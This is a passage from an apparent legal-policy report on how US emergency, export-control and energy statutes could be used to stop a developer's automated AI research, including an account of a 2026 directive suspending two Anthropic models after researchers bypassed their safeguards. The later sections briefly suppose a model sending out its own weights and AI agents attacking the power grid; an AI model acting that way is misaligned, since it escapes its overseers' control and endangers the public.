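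### Expiry and the proposals to narrow Title I

Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service, and has let it lapse at least twice in the past 40 years. One lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the Gulf War. The other began in October 2025 and ended that November, when Congress extended the Act to 30 January 2026. The annual defence bill then moved the expiry date to 30 September.

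The stopgap funding law pushed Title I's expiry back to 11 December through a one-sentence change in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The law passed by 90 votes to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported, and Trump signed it in early September. Cohen (2026), in *BGOV Budget*, wrote on 7 December that negotiators had not agreed on the next funding package and that the text of both the funding and defence bills was likely to appear that day. Title I was therefore still in force on 7 December, with four days left.

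If it lapsed, a president who received a warning the following week could not issue new orders under the general power. Section 707 would survive, so companies would still be protected for having obeyed earlier orders. The part of section 101 that covers priorities and allocations to maximise domestic energy supplies would also survive, because Congress separately provided for that in 1975. It would be little use against a company running experiments on its own servers.

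Congress might narrow Title I even if it renews it. Critics have long complained about how widely presidents use the Act. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the Act a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention. In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for the DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, which would extend the expiring provisions to September 2031 and restrict Title I. As of August, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

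According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let a president use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The drafting may be less restrictive. Representative Warren Davidson offered a version of the proposal in June as an amendment to the defence bill. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026) places the emergency condition in section 101(b), which concerns control of the civilian market. Read literally, the condition would apply to a national rationing scheme for chips but not to a rated order or to a directive about one developer's data centre.

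A president could satisfy the condition just by declaring an emergency. The time limit would have more effect. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would let the president control a material's general distribution for up to one year. The president could add up to 180 days by reporting to Congress that national defence required it, but could not delegate that task.

The most useful change for the hypothetical developer might be the deletion of "or appropriate" from section 101(a) under Davidson's amendment, so that an order had to be necessary to promote the national defence. The developer could then argue that a smaller diversion of chips, or a few more inspections, would have been enough. The same amendment would make some orders easier by letting agencies waive regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I. If those technologies included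 AI, officials could set aside the rule that lets a company refuse to supply something it has never sold. Because the waiver is for speeding up purchases, it would help a government that wanted to use the developer's model much more than one that wanted to stop the research.

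## Export controls on models

Unlike Title I of the Defense Production Act, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Officials can also use the 2018 act without declaring an emergency. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used it against Anthropic, which took its two most capable models offline for 18 days. This was the first time the US government had forced a company to withdraw a leading AI model.

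### How the controls work

The Act covers dual-use items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, implements it through the Export Administration Regulations. Whether a company needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS publishes a list of sensitive items with classification numbers, which exporters use to work out which destinations require a licence. It can also require a licence for an unlisted item if the recipient or the intended use is dangerous enough.

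A licence requirement can apply to an export, which sends an item out of the United States; a re-export, which sends it from one foreign country to another; or an in-country transfer, which changes who has the item or how it is used within one foreign country. A file shared between two Americans in California falls into none of these categories.

The regulations do cover some conduct inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, this counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, which lawyers call a deemed export. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so the rule would cover an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa but not an Indian colleague with a green card.

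Companies usually learn what needs a licence from published rules. But BIS can also send one company a private "is-informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it published a broader rule.

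S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Those departments do review licence applications. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, can therefore impose the restriction alone, but the company may have to satisfy all four departments to get a licence to continue.

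### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for cyber defence. Government agencies had tested Fable and approved its launch, according to people close to the matter cited in *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times.

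Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Until further notice, the company had to apply for a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered transfers to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

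Americans could legally keep using both models, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the ban also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone that night. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka pointed out that the company could have kept much of the service running if it had collected users' nationalities, which it had chosen not to do to protect their privacy.

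The security concern arose from a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. David Sacks, defending the government, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws were minor, that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same flaws.

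Anthropic seems to be right on the narrow technical question. It later tested several weaker models, including some from its competitors, and found that they could reproduce the results. It also reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But the bypass may not have been officials' only concern. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports that an administration official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems. That would be a reason to restrict any model with these abilities, whether or not Amazon's report had exaggerated the problem.

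### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed under the original restrictions until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access the next day.

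The withdrawal was conditional. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, lists three commitments from Lutnick's final letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not say what would count as a breach or give the company a right to a hearing or an appeal.

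Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. It promised government evaluators expanded early access to future models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so the ban doesn't explain all of it. Still, the government gained promises of disclosure and a little redirected compute from a dispute about foreign access. Under the Defense Production Act, it would have needed separate legal grounds to compel each.

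### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) analyses. One is section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the 2018 Act, which directs the commerce secretary to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The text on FindLaw allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which describes an is-informed letter well.

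The section, however, applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets up a process for several departments to identify these technologies together, with public notice and comment. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the required process. Kessler told Congress in July that the directive had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. His answer makes sense for is-informed letters in general, but it is less convincing for one that relied on a section with its own interagency process.

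The government could reasonably argue for acting before the final rule is ready, because an interim control would be pointless if officials had to wait months for public comments before imposing it. But the section seems to assume that the government has already identified the technology by the time it imposes an interim control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also often issues rules without public comment under a general exemption in the Act, as it did in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). However, a court might well decide that a general exemption does not remove a specific comment requirement elsewhere in the same Act. No earlier practice settles the question, since Commerce had never used this power before, according to an export control expert cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*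 (2026).

Lutnick also relied on section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS does not have to show that an item has already reached them. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for seeing a risk. But Lutnick's ban covered every foreign person, and the firm found no precedent for using the rule so broadly.

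The best defence of that breadth is that a Chinese intelligence service would be unlikely to open an account in its own name. It could use a front company in France, which Anthropic would have had trouble spotting because it could not verify nationality. This argument is fairly good for anonymous customers but much weaker for a Canadian engineer on Anthropic's payroll, whose identity the company knows. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible.

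### Whether a model is technology

Both provisions apply only to items that the export regulations cover. The Act defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of some other item, and the regulations say "required" instead of "necessary". A blueprint for a jet engine clearly qualifies, because someone could use it to build the engine. Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos was the necessary information. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to 1996 or earlier, long before today's AI existed.

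Model weights fit the definition more easily. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein calls them the actual technology. BIS tried to control them in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when it published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created classification number 4E091 for the private weights of certain advanced models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

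The rule had not been rescinded by the time of the Anthropic letter, though Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both treat it as if it had. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the rule was still part of the regulations, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised clients that it remained legally in effect. So when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic a month later, his department still had a published control on model weights. It had told its officials to ignore that control, and Lutnick relied on other grounds.

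The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The change removed classification 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. Officials who wanted to control model weights after a warning that AI is automating AI research would therefore need a new letter or a new rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could set technical thresholds and put the models that meet them in 0Y521, a holding classification. Every developer could then see which models needed a licence.

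Rozenshtein also considers whether a model's answers could count as technology. A model's instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, for example, might be information necessary to develop that tool. This theory avoids some of the problems with controlling the model itself, because a user clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular answers, and most of their answers have nothing to do with any controlled item.

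### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Even if Fable and Mythos were controlled technology, the government had to show that letting a foreigner use them was an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely, without receiving its technology or source code, is not an export. Companies have relied on those opinions since, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted BIS already had that power.

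The deemed-export rule has a similar limit, because it covers only a release of technology or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to say that Anthropic releases a model's technology to someone who only reads its answers.

The government's best reply is that giving people access to a model's answers may be a slow way of releasing the technology. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model to copy its abilities. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the regulations already deal with something similar. A skilled engineer can sometimes, with much work, reconstruct a program's readable source code from the object code that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule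 expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), the export lawyer Loveless sets out a more sympathetic reading of the order, in which export controls have always covered intangible technology and a cautious official would stop the possible export first and argue about the technical details afterwards. That approach is sensible when officials are unsure about the facts, but it doesn't help much when the doubt is whether the law covers remote use at all.

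The Harvard essay says Anthropic might have relied on an exception for widely disseminated software, since so many people were using Fable. But the public had never received a copy of the weights. Anthropic would have had some trouble arguing both that using a model gives the user nothing that counts as technology and that the same use had widely disseminated the model.

The government's case was therefore weakest for ordinary foreign customers, who were most of the people the order was meant to keep out. It was strongest for foreign employees who could handle the weights directly. According to the Harvard essay, that kind of access probably does involve a release of technology. A customer sued over the directive on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

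### What a letter would do to the hypothetical developer

An is-informed letter would affect the hypothetical developer's foreign researchers and its data centres in two other countries. It would not cut off any customers, because the developer has not released its newest model.

Sending weights to a data centre abroad is the clearest kind of export. A letter from BIS could stop the developer from sending its newest model overseas to escape an order under the Defense Production Act. The letter would have to cover later versions too, because automated research might produce a new one within weeks. Copies already abroad would be harder to control, because if the developer kept running them in the same place for the same purpose, there might be no new export or transfer for BIS to restrict.

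Inside the United States, the letter could bar foreign researchers from the weights and the training code. It is less clear whether the letter could stop them from using the model through an internal chat window, since customers use it in much the same way. But an AI system doing research writes a great deal of code. If a foreign researcher opened new training code to check it, the developer would be releasing source code, which the deemed-export rule expressly covers. To cover such releases, the letter would have to name that code as well as the model.

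Barring foreign nationals from the technology would slow the research, though perhaps not by much. Suppose that AI systems do 80 per cent of the work and that 40 per cent of the human researchers are foreign nationals. If the human researchers all contributed equally, the developer would lose 8 per cent of its research effort. The loss could be far larger if those barred made decisions that nobody else could make. Even so, the loss shrinks as AI systems do more of the research, so such a rule would have hurt a frontier developer much more in 2023 than it would after a warning.

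It could also remove people needed for safety, because some of the foreign staff would probably be safety researchers or engineers who check what the AI systems are doing. Rozenshtein made a similar point about Anthropic, where a strict control on the weights could have kept out researchers needed to fix the government's security concern. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees after two weeks, which suggests that officials came to see a drawback in excluding them. After a research automation warning, BIS could license foreign staff for monitoring and safety work while refusing licences for work on stronger models, although the two kinds of work often use the same code.

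A developer could continue its research if it kept the weights and code in the United States and shared them only with citizens and permanent residents, because there would be no export, deemed or otherwise. The Act lets BIS take "any other action necessary" to carry it out, but an order to stop Americans from doing research inside the United States would not be carrying out a law about exports. Officials could argue that foreign spies might steal the results. That risk would be a good reason to make the developer protect its weights better, but a poor one for treating research that nobody has stolen as an export.

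A developer that depended heavily on foreign staff or servers might still agree to slow down. BIS could attach conditions to its licences, such as regular reports on automated research or a limit on how many experiments the AI systems could run without human approval. The developer might well decide that the licences were not worth these conditions if it could replace its foreign researchers with AI systems.

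### Speed, secrecy and selective use

The models were offline by the end of the evening on the day Lutnick sent the June letter. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the issue with officials that day, though Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it, as most companies would under threat of criminal penalties. So a letter with a doubtful legal basis could still give a government a couple of weeks.

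The same letter would probably not shut down an internal research programme. Both models went offline because Anthropic did not know which of its customers were foreign, but an employer generally knows this about its staff or can find out quickly. The hypothetical developer could comply fully by blocking its foreign researchers' accounts within hours, while its automated experiments kept running.

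Because officials acted quickly, they also dealt with some of the consequences afterwards. The ban cut off allied governments and companies that were using the models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's purpose for this reason. The European Commission, which had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, had to work out what the directive meant for EU citizens.

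The government did not publish the letter. The public learned of it from Anthropic's announcement and an Axios report citing an administration official. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. Even the four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick had to rely on public accounts and conversations with experts. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. After a research automation warning, some secrecy would be easier to justify, since a detailed public order could show thieves which model was worth stealing. But if the developer and BIS both kept quiet, other companies and foreign governments might not learn that there had been a warning.

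The letter applied only to Anthropic, although other companies' models had comparable abilities. Anthropic was already in litigation with the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and Pete Hegseth celebrated the new restrictions on social media. The administration said the two disputes were unrelated, and there is some evidence for this. On 26 June, OpenAI, which had no such dispute, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the government's request, which suggests officials were worried about powerful models generally. That worry does not explain why officials threatened Anthropic with prosecution but only made a request of OpenAI, unless Anthropic had refused an earlier request to pause, as officials claimed.

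*The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, calls the directive the compulsory approval system that Trump's June executive order had disclaimed. This is a weak legal objection, since the order left agencies' existing powers alone, but it may be about right as a description of how companies now see the supposedly voluntary process. According to S&P Global, Kessler said at the July hearing that companies now knew BIS could restrict their models if they stayed outside that process.

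If, after a warning, BIS sent a letter restricting only one developer's foreign staff and servers, rivals without letters could hire the researchers and continue the same work. BIS could write to every frontier developer on the same day, but it would need a separate reason to think each company's models posed an unacceptable risk. If the warning came from an evaluation of one company, officials might not yet have such evidence about the others.

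## Emergency economic powers, and powers over networks and electricity

An export letter can stop a model from crossing a border or reaching a foreign person, but it has little effect on what Americans do with the model at home. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) goes further by letting the president control how people hold and use property inside the United States, provided that a foreigner has an interest in that property. The Act has no expiry date, so it would still be available if the Defense Production Act lapsed. When LawAI surveyed possible powers over AI, IEEPA was the sole or main statute behind 65 of the 71 emergencies that presidents had declared since 1976.

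### What the president has to show

Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the president may use emergency economic powers only to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president must also declare a national emergency over that threat.

The order must also concern property in which a foreign country or a foreign national has "any interest". If it does, the president can investigate, block, regulate, compel or prohibit almost any dealing with the property, including buying, holding, using, transferring or importing it. If property is blocked, or frozen, the owner keeps it but cannot do anything with it without a licence.

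Officials can block property while still investigating. In December 2001 the Treasury did this to the Global Relief Foundation, an Islamic charity incorporated in Illinois. The charity argued that its money belonged to an American corporation. The federal appeals court in Chicago refused to lift the freeze, because the foreigners whom the charity meant to help had an interest in the money. So holding legal title to its property does not necessarily exempt an American company from IEEPA.

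Wilfully breaking an IEEPA order carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with up to one year under the Defense Production Act. IEEPA does not let the president take over an American company, because it allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only from foreigners who took part.

### The TikTok orders and the exception for information

IEEPA does not let the president regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials", such as films, publications and photographs. Congress added this exception in 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, and extended it to every format and medium in 1994. Another exception protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

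Both exceptions hindered President Trump's attempt to restrict TikTok, a video app with more than 100 million American users, in 2020. That August he found that the app's Chinese ownership let China collect Americans' data and spread propaganda. In September the Commerce Department said it would prohibit five kinds of transaction, including distributing the app through app stores and hosting it on American servers. The department did not forbid anyone to post a video, and the government argued that it was regulating only deals between businesses.

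Two courts blocked the prohibitions, one focusing on their effect and the other on their purpose. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), brought by three video creators, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found that the department was indirectly regulating information, because without app stores and hosting, Americans could no longer exchange videos with users abroad. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that, according to the government's own documents, the prohibitions were meant to stop the flow of data to China and the spread of propaganda, both of which consisted of text, images, video and audio. The court also faulted the department for ignoring the obvious alternative of waiting to see whether TikTok's owner sold the app.

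The choice of test could decide a case about AI. An order that shut down a popular chatbot with foreign users might fail the effect test whatever the officials' reasons, but it could pass the purpose test if they were worried about automated research rather than what people were reading. An order confined to an unreleased model would be more likely to pass both tests, because the public was never exchanging anything through it.

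LawAI is unsure whether sending model weights abroad counts as exporting information. The government could rely on a 2011 case about planning software that an American had sold to Iran. *Court Upholds Iranian Trade Sanctions* (2011), a blog post on the decision, describes the software as a "dynamic" tool that projected demand from variables the user chose. The appeals court held that the exception for information did not protect the software. It accepted the Treasury's view that the exception leaves out material "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the deal. The Pennsylvania court later read that decision as distinguishing mass-produced works, which the president cannot regulate, from works made to one buyer's specifications.

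On that reading, a model's answers look custom-made, because the model writes each one for a particular user. Weights are harder to classify, because they are a finished file, but a developer that keeps them private contributes little to the public exchange of ideas that Congress wanted to protect. The 2011 decision is also less secure now, because the court deferred to the Treasury's interpretation and the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024. Officials could strengthen their position by first putting the weights under export control, since the exception does not cover exports that the government already controls on certain security grounds.

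No appeals court ruled on the TikTok prohibitions before President Biden revoked the underlying order in June 2021. Congress passed a statute aimed at TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

### The tariff ruling of 2026

In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs, including a 25 per cent duty on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10 per cent on imports from all trading partners. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

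Only three of the six justices in the majority, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine, so there was no majority for applying it to IEEPA. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh dissented. The three who applied the doctrine refused to make an exception for emergency statutes, and Roberts quoted a warning from *Youngstown*, the 1952 case on the seizure of steel mills, that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

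The ruling leaves the power to block transactions intact. The majority gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the Act allows, and it declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. However, Roberts described the Act's verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", which does not obviously cover an American company running experiments in its own building. The developer's lawyers would certainly quote that description, though it may not bind lower courts because the court did not need it to decide the case about tariffs.

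A president might also get fewer votes on the court in a case about research than in the tariff case. The dissenters in the tariff case had joined earlier decisions applying the major questions doctrine, and Kavanaugh argued for an exception to it in foreign affairs. That exception would help a president who blocked a Chinese investor more than one who closed a laboratory in California.

### What IEEPA could reach at the developer

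The hypothetical developer has several foreign connections that a president could use, if the emergency concerned a foreign threat and the order helped to deal with it. Its supply of new chips may matter most. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Supreme Court has just said that the president can block imports. Banning further imports by the developer would not require the finding of scarcity that a market-wide cap needs under the Defense Production Act. The ban would not affect chips that the developer had already installed and paid for, in which the foreign seller no longer had an interest.

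The president could also order the developer to stop using its data centres abroad. An American company is subject to American jurisdiction wherever it operates. If it rents the building or servers from a foreign firm, that firm has an interest in that property. The order could therefore apply to copies of the model already abroad, which export controls may not cover.

Restricting the developer's funding and sales would have less effect on the research. The president could stop foreigners from buying new shares in the developer, which would hurt the developer if it needed their money for its next data centre. LawAI suggests requiring American companies to pass safety evaluations before they sell AI subscriptions abroad, but the developer might give up foreign sales of its older models and keep using its newest one for research.

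A president can easily use IEEPA against foreign companies that rent computing power in the United States. Biden relied on it when he ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers. But if the AI developer rents spare servers to such companies, banning foreign customers would free those servers for the developer's own automated research.

The government could partly replace section 705 of the Defense Production Act with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) as a way to compel disclosure. Under IEEPA, the president can demand sworn reports and company records about transactions and property with a foreign interest, even before a transaction happens. Officials could ask where all overseas copies of the weights were and which foreign investors had rights to information about the research. They would have more trouble justifying questions about experiments that American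 staff ran on American servers.

### Whether the research itself is within reach

To justify stopping the domestic research, officials would probably first cite the risk of theft. Foreign intelligence services have reason to want a model that can do AI research. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat the security of the leading laboratories as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies. A president could find that foreign spies pose an extraordinary threat and that the developer cannot protect each new model in time, since it might be producing a better one every few weeks. A pause would then limit what the spies could steal.

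Courts would be unlikely to reject the finding that a threat exists. The Pennsylvania court in the TikTok case accepted that declaring an emergency may be an essentially political decision. Judges can still check whether an order stays within the statute, but the government can show them classified evidence without showing it to the company.

The developer's best reply would probably be that a spy who wants the weights has no legal interest in them. Theft can count as the foreign threat that IEEPA requires, but officials would need another basis for showing a foreign interest in the property.

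The government might argue that a developer's foreign shareholders have an interest in its property. The Chicago court held that foreigners who stood to benefit from a charity's money had an interest in that money, so foreigners who benefit from a company's profits arguably have an interest in its servers and its model. But the charity was raising money to spend on people abroad, whereas shareholders normally own their shares and not the company's equipment. The Treasury treats a company as automatically blocked only if sanctioned people own at least half of it. Nearly every large listed company in the United States has some foreign shareholders, so the argument would let a president control most of American business after declaring one emergency. Judges are unlikely to read "interest" that broadly, since they refused to read "regulate" as including a power to impose tariffs.

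A president could instead name the AI race as the threat, on the theory that competition from Chinese laboratories is pushing American companies to automate research before they can supervise it. That pressure comes at least partly from abroad. But IEEPA powers are available only to "deal with" the declared threat, and if the danger is that China will get ahead, stopping an American developer makes it worse. The theory would work better if China had agreed to a matching limit, because the order would then be part of an arrangement that reduced the pressure. Even so, the agreement would not give any foreigner an interest in the developer's American servers.

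An IEEPA order that halted the domestic research would therefore probably fail, most likely for lack of a foreign interest. It might still work briefly. In 2020 the Commerce Department published its TikTok prohibitions nine days before the first was due to take effect, and TikTok obtained an injunction on the last of those days. To make a halt last even a week, a president would have to give the developer far less notice.

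### Closing or controlling communications facilities

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president emergency powers over communications equipment, whoever owns it. Lawyers usually cite the section by its U.S. Code number, section 606. The conditions for using these powers differ for radio and wire equipment.

Officials may close radio stations or take control of them if the president proclaims a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or another national emergency, or is acting to keep the country neutral. The president must also consider the step necessary for national security or defence. The same power covers any device that emits electromagnetic radiation across a wide range of frequencies and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

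LawAI notes that "device" could arguably cover most computers, servers and data centres. The condition about navigation makes that reading very hard to accept, because pilots could not navigate by a server. Congress added the condition in 1951, when it feared that enemy bombers would find American cities by following radio signals. LawAI considers the power unlikely to be used for AI and says that nobody has ever used it. However, President Franklin Roosevelt did rely on section 606 in December 1941 to let officials close or take over radio stations.

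The provision on wires fits a data centre better. It lets the president close or control "any facility or station for wire communication", and the Act defines wire communication to include the equipment and services that go with sending signals by cable. A data centre exchanges huge amounts of data with the outside world over optical fibre, and its thousands of chips send signals to each other through cables. But the president must first proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. A general national emergency is not enough, so a warning that AI is automating AI research could not trigger this power on its own.

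Even then, the developer could argue that Congress was thinking of telephone exchanges and telegraph offices, which exist to carry messages, while a research cluster uses cables to compute. If every building with a computer network counted as a wire communication facility, the president could close almost any office in the country. A court would probably be more willing to accept an order to shut off the fibre lines into the data centre than one to shut the data centre itself.

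Cutting those lines would make it much harder for a thief, or the model, to send the weights out, and would stop several sites from training one model together. The developer could still run automated research within a single site, with staff working in the building. The order would mainly secure the model, and would slow research only to the extent that it relied on outside connections.

### Emergency electricity orders

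Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act applies in wartime or when the Department of Energy finds an emergency. The emergency can arise from a sudden rise in demand, from a shortage of electricity, generating or transmission facilities, or fuel or water for power stations, or from "other causes". The department can act without notice or a hearing.

In 2025 the department used this power mainly to keep old power stations open. After its order for the Campbell coal plant, it required oil and gas units at the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania to stay available, and in December it did the same for coal units in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado. During a severe winter storm in January 2026, it authorised the Texas grid operator to call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites. That order came closer to what a government might want after a warning, because it treated data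 centres as facilities officials could direct in an emergency. But it was meant to leave more electricity for other users, and a data centre that switches to its own generators keeps computing.

The section lets the department require "temporary connections of facilities" and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity. It does not mention disconnecting anyone. The government could argue that a power to direct delivery includes a power to decide who goes without. That reading is reasonable in a real shortage, when electricity sent to a hospital cannot also go to a data centre. Data centres might cause such a shortage themselves, and the section lists a sudden increase in demand as an emergency.

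The section is much harder to apply to a case where the grid has plenty of power and officials object to what a customer does with it. "Other causes" comes at the end of a list about electricity supply, and the department's regulations define an emergency as an unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy. A court would probably hold that dangerous research is not an emergency of this kind. If officials used a real shortage as an excuse, they would have to explain why they had cut off one AI developer and not the other large users nearby. A Texas law of 2025 gives clearer authority to cut off large users, though it too is meant to protect the grid. It requires large new users, including data centres, to install equipment that lets the grid operator cut their supply during a shortage.

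The legal position would change if AI agents attacked the grid. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act lets the president identify a "grid security emergency", which includes a cyberattack on the electronic systems that keep critical parts of the grid reliable. The Department of Energy can then give orders, initially lasting up to 15 days, to the owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure. If the attack came from the developer's data centre, and the data centre counted as a user, an order to disconnect it could well be lawful. Officials would need evidence of an attack or of imminent danger, and a report on the speed of the research would not provide it.

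Cutting the power is also a crude way to stop automated research, because it would shut down commercial services, safety monitoring and any other company's work in the same building. It might not stop the research for long if the developer had its own gas turbines on the site, as some large AI data centres do.

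## Requisition and compensation

A government that took over a data centre, instead of cutting off its electricity, could choose what to keep running. Requisition is the compulsory acquisition or use of private property by the state, normally with payment. American officials would need a statute that let them do it, and the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution would require them to pay "just compensation" for any private property they took for public use. How much they owed, if anything, would depend on what they did:

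- If the government acquires property outright, it normally owes the market value.
- If it uses property for a while and gives it back, it owes rent, and sometimes more.
- If it orders the owner to stop using the property, it usually owes nothing.
- If it makes a company reveal secrets, the result depends mostly on who else learns them and what officials had promised.

People often call all of these measures nationalisation. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word obscures more specific questions about who holds a system, who may use it and who decides on its release, and treats formal seizure as the most extreme of a range of controls. A government could settle all three questions for the hypothetical developer's newest model without owning any shares in the company.

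### The seizure powers that remain

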